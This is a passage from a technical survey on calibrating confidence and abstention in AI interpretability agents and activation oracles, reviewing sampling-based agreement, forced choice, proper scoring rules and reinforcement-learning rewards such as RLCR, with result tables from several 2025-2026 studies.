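Simply allowing models to abstain had erratic effects. Llama stopped answering almost entirely, while Gemini still answered 70% of the questions. I-CALM targeted abstentions better on all three models. Asking for a confidence score was important. Without it, GPT-5 mini answered 25% of the questions instead of 56%, and $J$ fell to 0.30. But for GPT-5 mini, ranking answers by stated confidence and keeping the same share of them worked slightly better than I-CALM, with a $J$ of 0.482.

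The announced payoffs influenced the models, but not as real payoffs would. With +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining, answering has the higher expected payoff only if the probability of being right is above 0.7. A penalty of −100 raises this threshold to about 0.994, so a model that followed the payoffs would have abstained on almost everything. But GPT-5 mini abstained on about the same share of the questions it would have got wrong, 48% with a penalty of −1 and 47% with a penalty of −100. When offered +40 for abstaining, far more than the +1 for being right, it still answered 68% of the questions it would have got right. A reward that changes the model's weights might have a stronger effect.

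Nobody appears to have tried I-CALM on an interpretability agent, and Zong and colleagues leave answers that contain several claims for future work.

### Five ways to get a confidence from an oracle

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on interpretability agents. It tests four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters, two built on Qwen models and two on Gemma models. The targets are the Taboo models, each with one of 20 secret words.

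For each sample, the target processes a message such as "Hint me". The researchers take the activations of the last ten tokens at one layer, insert them into the oracle, and ask the oracle for the secret word. Twenty words, 100 messages and three phrasings of the question give 6,000 samples for each method on each oracle. If the oracle's output contains any of the 20 words, the first one to appear is its answer. An output with none of them counts as wrong.

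*Answer probability.* A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes. This method multiplies the probabilities of the tokens that spell the answer:

$$c = \prod_{t \in \text{answer}} p(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

A word made of two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.9 gets a confidence of 0.72, their product. This tends to be too low because an oracle can express the same answer in several ways, and the product counts only one of them.

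The researchers measure confidence by *agreement*. They ask the same question 20 times with random sampling, take the most common word as the answer, and use its share of the outputs as the confidence. If 15 of the 20 outputs name "blue", the confidence is 75%. This counts different phrasings of the same answer together. A lower sampling *temperature* makes the oracle's outputs less varied, which raises the agreement.

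*Written number.* After the oracle answers, it receives a second message, "On a scale of 0 to 100, how confident are you?" The confidence is the number it writes, divided by 100.

*Label probabilities.* The second message now asks for one of five labels, from "very low" to "very high". The researchers compute the probability the oracle assigns to each label, without having it write its choice, and rescale the five probabilities to sum to 1. In the version shown below, the confidence is the probability of "very high".

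*Forced choice.* Here the researchers supply the list of 20 words. They compute the probability $P(a)$ that the oracle would write each word $a$ as its answer, choose the word with the highest probability, and divide by the total:

$$c(a) = \frac{P(a)}{\sum_{b} P(b)} .$$

Each cell below gives accuracy, expected calibration error and AUROC, in that order. The agreement figures use a temperature of 1.0.

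| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 41% / 0.255 / 0.840 | 23% / 0.131 / 0.835 | 22% / 0.037 / 0.666 | 43% / 0.151 / 0.905 |
| Agreement over 20 samples | 40% / 0.057 / 0.829 | 23% / 0.147 / 0.851 | 22% / 0.177 / 0.724 | 43% / 0.134 / 0.887 |
| Written number | 41% / 0.582 / 0.516 | 23% / 0.753 / 0.404 | 22% / 0.783 / 0.500 | 43% / 0.562 / 0.531 |
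| Label probabilities | 41% / 0.425 / 0.812 | 23% / 0.069 / 0.778 | 22% / 0.181 / 0.635 | 43% / 0.088 / 0.813 |
| Forced choice | 65% / 0.078 / 0.940 | 53% / 0.080 / 0.936 | 59% / 0.090 / 0.922 | 55% / 0.131 / 0.959 |

The confidence that the oracles write is close to useless. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" on essentially every sample, so its calibration error of 0.783 is the share of its answers that were wrong. The Qwen3.6-27B oracle wrote higher numbers on average when it was wrong than when it was right. In two samples from a target that hides the word "blue", it stated 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one. Confidence based on agreement was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

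Agreement separates right from wrong answers on all four oracles, but its raw values are not always good probabilities. One check is to compare its Brier score with the lazy agent's, which is $a(1-a)$ when the agent's constant confidence equals its accuracy $a$. On Qwen3-8B, agreement is much better, with a score of 0.163 against 0.240 for the constant. On Gemma-2-9B, the constant is better, with 0.171 against 0.183, though choosing it requires labelled answers to estimate the accuracy.

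All 6,000 samples come from 20 words, so they are far from independent. Torrielli and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole words, and their main comparisons between methods held in almost every resample.

Another limitation, which is harder to remove, is that part of the AUROC for free text comes from easy cases. Between 98% and 100% of the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words, and many were "secret", "password", "yes" or empty. A reader could discard those without a confidence score. It is unclear how well agreement would separate the right noun from a plausible wrong one.

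### Why the written number fails

The written number and the label probabilities come from nearly the same question about the same answer, but only the probabilities vary with correctness. This is because the researchers read the reply differently in each case. The oracle writes its number by choosing the most probable token at each step, which discards the probabilities of the alternatives.

Suppose the oracle gives "very high" a probability of 0.9 after one answer and 0.5 after another. "Very high" is the most probable label both times, so an oracle that wrote out its choice would write the same words, and the difference would be visible only in the probabilities. Torrielli and colleagues observed something similar. "Very high" was the top label on nearly every sample, and the useful signal was in how much probability the other labels received.

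They suggest that the top label is always high because the oracle began as a chat model. Chat models tend to state high confidence whether or not they are right, and instruction tuning strengthens this tendency. The explanation fits two studies they cite, in which an ordinary language model's activations predicted its errors but its written confidence did not. It remains a conjecture, since they did not vary the oracle's chat training.

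Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found the same pattern in yes-or-no questions. Oracles built on Qwen often answer "No" regardless of the question. When asked whether a chain of reasoning was sycophantic, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. But comparing the scores it gave to "Yes" and "No" produced an AUROC of 0.83. Jakkli and colleagues had measured 0.55 to 0.60 on their own sycophancy test, which used just 20 prompts.

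These results show that the oracle has an internal signal of its own errors, so training could try to make its stated confidence reflect that signal. Without the signal, a reward for stated confidence could teach the oracle little beyond its average accuracy. To be useful, the trained confidence would have to track errors better than the label probabilities, which need no training.

### When the answer is on a list

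Forced choice improves the answers as well as the confidence, raising accuracy on Gemma-2-9B from 22% to 59%. On every oracle, the most confident half of the forced choices is right at least 90% of the time, so an auditor who abstained on the other half would get fairly reliable answers.

Torrielli and colleagues explain the gain by *surface form competition*. The probabilities of everything a model could write sum to 1. Generic words like "secret" take up much of that total, and can be more probable than the true word even when the true word is much more probable than the other nouns. Forced choice excludes the generic words by restricting the oracle to a list of candidates. When a free-text answer named no candidate, forced choice recovered the secret word in 32% to 48% of cases. Even when none of the 20 sampled answers named the word, it succeeded in 23% to 30% of cases, compared with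 5% for a random guess from the list. The oracle can therefore extract more from the activations than its free-text answers show.

Jakkli and colleagues had found weak evidence of this. Their oracle chose the right explanation for a change of direction in the target's reasoning from four options 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model given only the text. But the test had 15 questions, so the gap is about three answers.

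The candidate list has to contain the correct word, because the forced-choice formula always divides 100% among the candidates, even when the oracle gives all of them very low probabilities. If one word has a probability of one in a million and the other 19 together have one in ten million, the first gets a confidence of 91%. The method could therefore name a secret word with high confidence when an ordinary model has none. Torrielli and colleagues did not test such cases. A "none of these" option might help, but its wording would compete for probability in the same way.

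### When there is no list

An auditor who can't list the answers might still have some labelled examples from other targets. Torrielli and colleagues use these to choose the temperature for agreement, picking from several the one at which average agreement comes closest to accuracy on the labelled words. The best temperature ranged from 1.0 on Qwen3-8B to 2.0 on Qwen3.6-27B. On Gemma-2-9B, a temperature of 1.75 cut the calibration error from 0.177 to 0.040. Five labelled words were enough to get near the best values.

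On Qwen3-8B, using 10 samples instead of 20 raised the calibration error only slightly, from 0.057 to 0.069, and left the AUROC about the same. With 3 samples, the error rose to 0.240.

Labels also allow *post hoc calibration*, which fits a curve that converts raw scores into probabilities. The answer probability then becomes about as well calibrated as agreement, at the cost of one output instead of 20. Much of this success depends on having labels for the same words that the auditor will meet later. For the method known as Platt scaling, the calibration error of the answer probability changed as follows:

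| Oracle | Fitted and tested on the same words | Fitted on ten words, tested on the other ten |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.258 → 0.018 | 0.172 → 0.128 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.138 → 0.030 | 0.142 → 0.030 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.046 → 0.026 | 0.072 → 0.101 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.152 → 0.021 | 0.184 → 0.040 |

On new words, the method worked for the two larger oracles, helped Qwen3-8B only a little, and made Gemma-2-9B worse. A probable reason is that some words are much easier to read than others. With agreement, the Qwen3-8B oracle found "moon" 83% of the time but "rock" only 12%.

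Recalibration cannot make an uninformative score informative. On familiar words, Platt scaling reduced the calibration error of Qwen3-8B's written confidence from 0.579 to 0.009, but it left the order of the scores unchanged, so the AUROC stayed near 0.5. The recalibrated scores are almost the same as the lazy agent's.

An auditor searching for an unknown hidden objective has neither candidates nor labels. For this case, Torrielli and colleagues recommend measuring agreement among answers sampled at a temperature of 1.0, mainly for deciding which answers to check first. The answer probability gives a similar ranking from a single output. They also tested whether the answer stayed the same when they changed the strength of the inserted activations, but this separated right from wrong answers less well, and on Gemma-2-9B it did no better than chance.

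Agreement is harder to count between paragraphs than between one-word answers, because someone has to decide which sentences make the same claim. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, measured agreement between free-form descriptions. Their explainer describes an activation in words, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description. They ran the explainer on the last ten tokens of a text, split the final description into claims, and counted how many of the earlier descriptions contained each one. Claims that recurred were more often true, and broad claims about the text's theme were more reliable than names and quotations. However, they could only check claims about the text, not claims about what the target model was computing.

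### Keeping only repeated answers

Bauer and colleagues sample ten answers and abstain unless at least eight agree. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. The rule kept answers for 19.4% of the items, and 94.3% of those answers were right.

To reach this precision, the rule rejects about 60% of the right answers along with roughly 98% of the wrong ones. In 1,000 questions, about 466 single answers would be right. The rule keeps 194 answers, of which about 183 are right and 11 wrong. A lower threshold keeps more right answers and more wrong ones. A trained oracle that abstains would have to do better than this at the same share of questions kept, but it could use much less compute, because it would need one output where the rule needs ten.

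The repetition filter also misses errors that an oracle makes every time. When Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, it repeatedly gave "10" or "12", even when the true answer was −8,369. Sampling might have revealed other guesses, but an error that consistent could easily have produced high agreement.

### Training data that doesn't reward guessing

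Bauer and colleagues also traced some of the false claims to the oracle's training data. Part of the original mixture pairs activations with questions about details of the target's prompt. Many of these details may not be recoverable from the activations, but the oracle is still trained to give a specific answer. It can then reduce its training error only by guessing, much as it would under a right-or-wrong reward.

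The replacement uses the target's own reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads a chain of reasoning, splits it in two, and writes a question about the second part. The question must be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. For instance, the target may represent its next step before writing it. The workshop abstract of *Building Better Activation Oracles* calls these two requirements "targetedness" and "solvability".

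The new questions alone raised the oracle's score on the researchers' own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. Adding activations from more layers, using training text written by the target, and inserting the activations more strongly raised it to 0.435. The score for avoiding false claims rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, and the score for specificity from 0.076 to 0.205. At first, the new questions made the problem of false claims worse, which the researchers attribute to the oracle making more specific claims that a judge could mark wrong.

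These changes reduce the incentive to guess, but they don't teach abstention, because the new questions are all meant to be answerable. Questions like those removed from the original mixture could serve as unanswerable examples, with abstention as the target answer. They would be hard to label, because nobody can be sure that a detail is absent from an activation.

The same researchers made what may be the closest published attempt at training an interpretability agent to abstain and to report how well evidence supports its claims. They trained an oracle with GRPO, using a language model as the grader. The rubric rewarded answers that followed instructions, were specific, insightful and not obviously wrong, and changed when the activations came from a different context. It did not score confidence or abstention. Some test results improved and others got worse, and the researchers were not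 convinced that the new oracle was more useful. An earlier attempt with DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, often collapsed into repetitive output. The researchers concluded that the main obstacle was the grader, which could not reliably tell good answers from bad ones. Secret-word tasks avoid this problem because a program can check the answers.

### Calibrating an agent's whole run

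For a tool-using agent, 20 samples would mean 20 complete investigations. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, estimate confidence from one run. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, records the probability of every token that the agent writes, from its first plan to its final answer. It condenses these into 48 numbers, such as how much the probabilities fluctuate within a step, how they change between steps, how the first and last steps look, and how many steps there were. A logistic regression then converts the 48 numbers $\mathbf{x}$ into a confidence:

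$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x} + b)}} .$$

The weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ are learned from earlier runs with known outcomes. A few hundred runs are enough, and with so little data this simple model was more accurate and more stable than neural networks. A "reduced" version sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

The agents in these tests write Python code to use their tools, as HyVE does, but they answer questions rather than study other models. Each cell gives calibration error and AUROC on factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and expert-level questions (Humanity's Last Exam, HLE).

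| Method | SimpleQA | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.121 / 0.655 | 0.454 / 0.593 | 0.656 / 0.614 |
| Token probabilities of the last step, rescaled | 0.071 / 0.698 | 0.139 / 0.610 | 0.436 / 0.628 |
| Whole-run calibrator, reduced | 0.068 / 0.752 | 0.102 / 0.706 | 0.031 / 0.644 |

The confidence these agents state is slightly informative, unlike the numbers that oracles write. The whole-run calibrator improves on it everywhere. Its most striking result is a calibration error of 0.031 on HLE, but the AUROC there is only 0.644, so the calibrator probably learned mainly that runs on this benchmark usually fail.

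That kind of knowledge doesn't carry over well to different kinds of task. A calibrator fitted on SimpleQA worked well on HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, with an error of 0.070. On GPQA its error was 0.304, three times that of a calibrator fitted on GPQA itself. One fitted on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro had an error of 0.504 on HLE. Fitting on seven benchmarks together improved transfer. On GAIA, a held-out set of tool-use tasks, the combined calibrator had an error of 0.118, compared with 0.142 for one fitted on GAIA, although its AUROC was slightly lower (0.647 against 0.686).

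An interpretability agent would face a similar jump. Researchers could fit a calibrator on HyVE's runs, since the planted transformers show which labels were right, but they would want to use it on natural models, where the share of right explanations may be very different. The calibrator also produces one number for a whole run, while a report on an attention head may contain a dozen claims of varying quality. Its features describe how confidently the agent writes, so an experimental result such as a patching effect of 0.97 influences the score only if it changes the probabilities of the text that follows.

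## Training stated confidence with proper scoring rules

Repeated sampling and post hoc calibration measure an agent's confidence from the outside. Reinforcement learning could instead train the agent to state a useful confidence level itself, using a few extra tokens per claim. This requires a reward function that gives the agent the highest expected reward when it states the true probability that its claim is correct.

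### Scores that make honesty the best policy

Suppose an agent makes a claim that has probability $p$ of being right and states a confidence of $q$. (Any particular claim is simply right or wrong. Here $p$ is the share of right claims among all those the agent would make on equally good evidence.) A *scoring rule* $S$ gives a penalty of $S(q,1)$ if the claim is right and $S(q,0)$ if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

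$$p\,S(q,1) + (1-p)\,S(q,0).$$

The rule is *proper* if this penalty is lowest at $q = p$, and *strictly proper* if it is lowest only there. For the Brier score, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

Changing $q$ affects only $(q-p)^2$, which is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

The *logarithmic score* gives a penalty of $-\ln q$ for a right claim and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. The derivative of its expected penalty with respect to $q$ is

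$$-\frac{p}{q} + \frac{1-p}{1-q} = \frac{q-p}{q(1-q)}.$$

This is negative below $p$ and positive above it, so the penalty is again lowest at $q = p$.

Some sensible-looking scores are not proper. The absolute error $|q-y|$, where $y$ is 1 for a right claim and 0 for a wrong one, has an expected value of $p + (1-2p)q$, which is linear in $q$. If $p$ is 0.6, this value falls as $q$ rises, so the agent minimizes its expected error by stating 100%.

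The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most near certainty. If a claim is wrong, raising its stated confidence from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the Brier penalty from 0.81 to 0.98 but doubles the logarithmic penalty from 2.3 to 4.6.

### A reward for being right and honest

A scoring rule on its own gives the agent no reason to be right, since a claim that is certain to be wrong gets a perfect score at a confidence of 0. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore add a point for a right answer. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses the reward

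$$R = y - (q-y)^2 .$$

Substituting the expected Brier penalty gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2 .$$

An honest agent scores $p^2$ on average, and any gap between $q$ and $p$ lowers that average by the square of the gap. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the agent also raises its average score by making the claim most likely to be right.

Suppose a claim that an attention head averages over the positions so far has a 60% chance of being right. Stating a confidence of 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 0.95 gives 0.36 − 0.35², or about 0.24. A reward for correctness alone would average 0.6 in both cases.

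For a tool-using agent, the formula has another useful consequence. Suppose one more patching experiment would move the probability of this claim to either 0.9 or 0.3, with equal chances. The average is still 0.6, so if the agent would make the same claim either way, a correctness reward gives it no reason to run the experiment. Under RLCR, the expected reward rises from 0.36 to (0.81 + 0.09)/2 = 0.45. The gain is the variance of $p$ across the possible results, so the most informative experiments earn the most. (Damani and colleagues' models had no experiments to run, so this is untested.)

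The formula also gives an agent little incentive to improve on hard tasks, where the agent is usually wrong. Raising $p$ from 0.05 to 0.10 adds 0.05 to a correctness reward but only 0.0075 to $p^2$.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one relevant paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The main tests used HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present and six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. Each cell gives accuracy, calibration error and AUROC.

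| Training | HotpotQA | Six other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% / 0.53 / 0.54 | 53.3% / 0.40 / 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% / 0.37 / 0.50 | 53.9% / 0.46 / 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, with a separate classifier for confidence | 63.0% / 0.07 / 0.66 | 53.9% / 0.24 / 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% / 0.03 / 0.69 | 56.2% / 0.21 / 0.68 |

The classifier is a second 7-billion-parameter model that learns to predict whether the first model's answers are right. On HotpotQA, it does nearly as well as RLCR. After both were trained on mathematics instead, the classifier was better than RLCR at telling right from wrong mathematics answers, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR's clearest advantage is on unfamiliar tasks, which matters for interpretability because researchers would train the agent on planted targets and use it on natural ones.

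The improvement in sorting right answers from wrong ones is modest, however. RLCR's Brier score on HotpotQA is 0.21, while an agent with the same accuracy that always stated 62.1% confidence would score 0.235. The averages also hide large differences between datasets. On CommonsenseQA, the model trained only for correctness looked well calibrated because it stated 85% to 100% confidence on every question and about 90% of its answers happened to be right.

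Most of the gain comes from the reward rather than the written analysis. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty only lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. Leaving the analysis out of RLCR raised the error from 0.03 to 0.09 and more than halved the output length. The gain also depends on the model. On Qwen3-8B, RLCR only reduced the error from 0.36 to 0.23.

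A different team, Lee and Lee (2026), reran RLCR in *RL-ARC* and got less favourable results. They trained models on mathematics and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks, including competition problems. With Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR cut the calibration error from 0.40 to 0.22, but accuracy fell from 56.9% to 54.8%. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy fell from 59.5% to 52.1%.

Lee and Lee's own method has the model state two confidences, one in its answer and one in the reasoning behind it. When the answer is right, the reward penalises any gap between the two. When the answer is wrong, the reward penalises confidence in the reasoning. The method raised the Llama model's accuracy to 56.7%, recovering part of what it had lost, and cut its calibration error on other kinds of task from 0.28 to 0.19.

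Although the agent states a separate confidence in its reasoning, this reward depends only on whether the answer is right, so sound and unsound reasoning that lead to the same answer get the same reward. This is a problem for interpretability agents, which can recall a right answer that their experiments do not support. The extra penalties also make the reward improper. If both penalties have a weight of 1, an agent with a 60% chance of being right gets the highest expected reward by stating 48%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from generally lower stated confidence.

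### Training only the confidence

Another option is to train only the stated confidence, not the answers. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) has Llama 3 8B answer a trivia question and then state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. Training treats the answer as fixed and rewards the confidence with the logarithmic score, keeping the probability slightly away from 0 and 1, where the penalty could become infinite. Because the reward doesn't affect how the model answers, the model can't improve its score by answering badly.

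| Source of the confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Number written by the original model | 0.346 | 0.586 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.113 | 0.821 |
| Probe trained on the model's activations | 0.019 | 0.817 |
| Number written after Rewarding Doubt | 0.023 | 0.859 |

The trained confidence score separates correct from incorrect answers better than agreement across outputs does, and it needs only one output. It also transfers better than the probe, a small classifier that uses the model's activations. On medical exam questions, the calibration error was 0.115 for the trained score, 0.210 for the probe and 0.448 for the original model. On CommonsenseQA, training left the calibration error about the same but raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.64.

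Bani-Harouni and colleagues also took a model trained to give single answers and tested it on questions that call for a list, with a confidence for each item. Its calibration error was 0.178, compared with 0.532 for the original model. This result is encouraging for reports that contain many claims, though items on a list are easier to check than statements about a mechanism.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, do without reinforcement learning. After the model answers, they read the probability $w_i$ that it assigns to each possible confidence $i$ from 0 to 100, and minimise

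$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} w_i\left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2 .$$

Reinforcement learning samples one number and scores it, whereas this loss scores all 101 numbers at once. Its expected value is

$$\sum_i w_i\left(\frac{i}{100} - p\right)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to $p$.

Three models were trained on HotpotQA, and each was tested on that dataset and four others. The average calibration error fell from 0.277 to 0.108 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.439 to 0.188 on Ministral 8B. It fell less on Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.378 to 0.287.

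ConfTuner's loss could suit the activation oracles that Torrielli and colleagues tested, whose label probabilities contain a useful signal that their written confidence lacks. The loss acts directly on such probabilities and trains the model to give the most accurate confidence number the highest probability, so the signal could appear in the oracle's written confidence.

### One reward or two

Researchers disagree about whether a single reward can improve both accuracy and calibration. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that the two goals conflict when a model is overconfident. Better calibration requires lower confidence, but making correct answers more probable raises average confidence, because correct answers tend to come with higher confidence. When they trained Qwen3-8B for correctness alone, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to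 above 0.98.

The proof of the conflict treats the model's accuracy as a fixed target for its confidence. In practice, better accuracy also narrows the gap between accuracy and confidence, and for a squared-error loss this effect is at least as large as the conflict. The experiments are therefore more convincing than the proof.

Their method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), applies a correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and a confidence reward only to the tokens that state the confidence number. The target for that number combines whether the answer was right with the share of the eight answers sampled for the same question that were right. The share gives a steadier signal than a single 0 or 1. Each table cell gives accuracy, calibration error and AUROC on a set of school-competition problems and on the much harder AIME 2024.

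| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 88.0% / 0.105 / 0.475 | 40.0% / 0.515 / 0.556 |
| RLCR | 90.2% / 0.051 / 0.782 | 32.8% / 0.224 / 0.823 |
| DCPO | 90.2% / 0.049 / 0.861 | 41.6% / 0.188 / 0.914 |

RLCR loses accuracy only on the harder set. This fits the weak incentive that $p^2$ provides when $p$ is small, though other explanations are possible. Across five mathematics benchmarks, removing DCPO's separation lowered accuracy from 60.8% to 57.3% and doubled the calibration error.

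Damani and colleagues had less success with a similar separation. They trained only the analysis and confidence of a model that had already finished its correctness training. Its AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.53, against 0.69 for RLCR. DCPO trains both parts at the same time, which may explain why it worked better.

DCPO's confidence reward uses absolute error, which is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose 60% of the answers to a question are right, and the confidence target gives equal weight to whether the individual answer is right and to the group's accuracy. The target is then 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones. A model that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones earns the most reward by stating 0.8, although only 60% of its answers are right. Combining DCPO's separation with a Brier reward for the confidence would avoid this overconfidence.

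Separation would also have a drawback for tool-using agents. If the confidence reward is not applied to the tokens in which the agent plans and runs its experiments, the agent loses the incentive RLCR gives it to run experiments that reveal which claims are doubtful.

### How GRPO can undo a proper score

Even with a proper scoring rule, the training algorithm can produce overconfidence. GRPO's advantage formula divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found that this division biases predictions of random outcomes.

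Suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and the group contains two predictions, 0.7 and 0.9. The reward is the negative Brier penalty.

| | Event happens (70%) | Event does not happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| Reward for 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| Advantage of 0.9 without the division | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| Advantage of 0.9 with the division | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

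The honest prediction has the higher average reward, but training makes 0.9 more probable. The prediction 0.9 scores 0.04 above the group average when the event happens and 0.16 below it when the event does not. The division scales both differences to a size of 1, so the result depends only on how often a prediction scores above the average, and 0.9 does so 70% of the time.

Bereket and Leskovec trained a simple model to predict events from 20 categories, each with its own frequency. With standard GRPO, which divides advantages by the standard deviation of rewards in each group, the model ended up predicting either 1% or 99% for each category, the most extreme values available, and its calibration error was 0.239. Without the division, the error was 0.002. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell, using results from real experiments.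 The error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. PPO and RLOO, two common algorithms that don't use this division, also gave well-calibrated predictions. These runs used the logarithmic score. For the Brier score, they computed the advantages without training a model and found the same bias.

The label of a planted target looks random to an agent whose evidence cannot determine it, even though the label is not random. Suppose 70% of the training targets have a behaviour that the agent's tools cannot detect. The agent should state 70% confidence that each target has it, but standard GRPO would push that number towards 100%.

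The division may also explain why two groups got different results with RLCR. Damani and colleagues removed the division, and their model used the whole range of confidences. Ma and colleagues describe GRPO with the division, and when they reran RLCR, its confidences collapsed towards the extremes.

### Reporting several hypotheses

An interpretability agent often has more than one explanation left when its experiments end. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system, for example, could not determine whether a feature responds to code and equations or to medical research. RLCR scores one answer and one confidence score, so the agent would have to pick one explanation, give it a middling confidence, and leave out the other.

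Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extend RLCR to $K$ distinct answers, each with its own confidence:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} y_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i - y_i)^2 .$$

When only one answer can be right, a further part of the reward requires the confidences to add up to no more than 1. This prevents an inconsistency that Damani and colleagues often found on unfamiliar datasets, where the confidences in competing answers to the same question added up to more than 1 when the answers were sampled separately.

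In one example, the model reads about a patient who has a fever and is coughing up blood. It reasons through the options and reports probabilities of 0.40 for tuberculosis, 0.30 for pneumonia and 0.30 for bronchitis.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on medical diagnosis, HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, and programming, and compared it with a single-answer RLCR model that they sampled several times. They report better calibration for whole sets of answers. The other results were as follows:

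| Task | Right answers per set | Accuracy of one answer | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, single answers | 0.65 | 55% | 1,378 |
| Diagnosis, several answers | 0.77 | 43% | 510 |
| HotpotQA, single answers | 0.22 | 17% | 1,782 |
| HotpotQA, several answers | 0.27 | 19% | 622 |
| Programming, single answers | 0.89 | 27% | 518 |
| Programming, several answers | 1.38 | 48% | 251 |

The model trained to give several answers covered more of the right ones than a single-answer model and wrote less than half as many tokens. On diagnosis, though, its first answer was right less often. For an auditor who can test three hypotheses, the extra coverage probably matters more than the lost accuracy.

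Using this for interpretability would require carefully defining rival hypotheses. "The MLP detects x" and "the MLP responds to x more than to other letters" can both be true, so their confidences need not add up to 1. It would be easier to start with a fixed list of exclusive roles, like the five that HyVE chooses from.

### Agents that use tools

The closest work to a calibrated interpretability agent is on agents that search the web or run code. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) first measured how tools affect an agent's stated confidence by comparing Qwen2.5-3B under three conditions: answering without tools, using a tool when prompted, and using it after reinforcement learning for correctness. The table gives the model's average stated confidence on questions it got wrong under all three conditions.

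| Questions and tool | No tool | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA, search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024, code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025, code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500, code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search raised the agent's confidence in its wrong answers, and running code lowered it. Even with code, the agent stated almost 90% confidence in those answers.

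Xuan and colleagues suggest that feedback explains the difference. Faulty code often produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns some text, which the agent may mistake for support. They did not test this explanation directly. The search questions were about facts and the code questions about mathematics, so the type of question could explain part of the difference.

If the explanation is right, an interpretability agent's tools may encourage overconfidence even though the agent runs them through code. An error message reveals a bug in the experiment but doesn't show that the hypothesis is false. Activation patching returns a number for any component and an activation oracle answers any question, much as a search engine returns results for any query. A patching experiment helps correct the agent's confidence only if the agent decides in advance which results would count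 against its hypothesis.

The researchers then trained search agents with rewards for both correctness and confidence. The agent reads a question, searches a copy of Wikipedia as often as it chooses, and finishes with an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. One family of rewards adds a weight $\lambda$ to RLCR:

$$R = y - \lambda(q-y)^2 .$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this is RLCR, and right and wrong answers given with a confidence of 0 both receive a reward of 0. With $\lambda = 1/3$, every right answer scores at least 2/3 more than any wrong one. An honest agent's expected reward becomes $\tfrac{2}{3}p + \tfrac{1}{3}p^2$, which restores the incentive to improve on hard questions.

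Their preferred design is the margin-separated calibration reward, or MSCR. A right answer earns $1 + \beta_1(1-(1-q)^2)$ and a wrong one earns $-\beta_2 q^2$, so right answers always earn at least 1 and wrong ones at most 0. The agent does best by stating

$$q = \frac{\beta_1 p}{\beta_1 p + \beta_2(1-p)},$$

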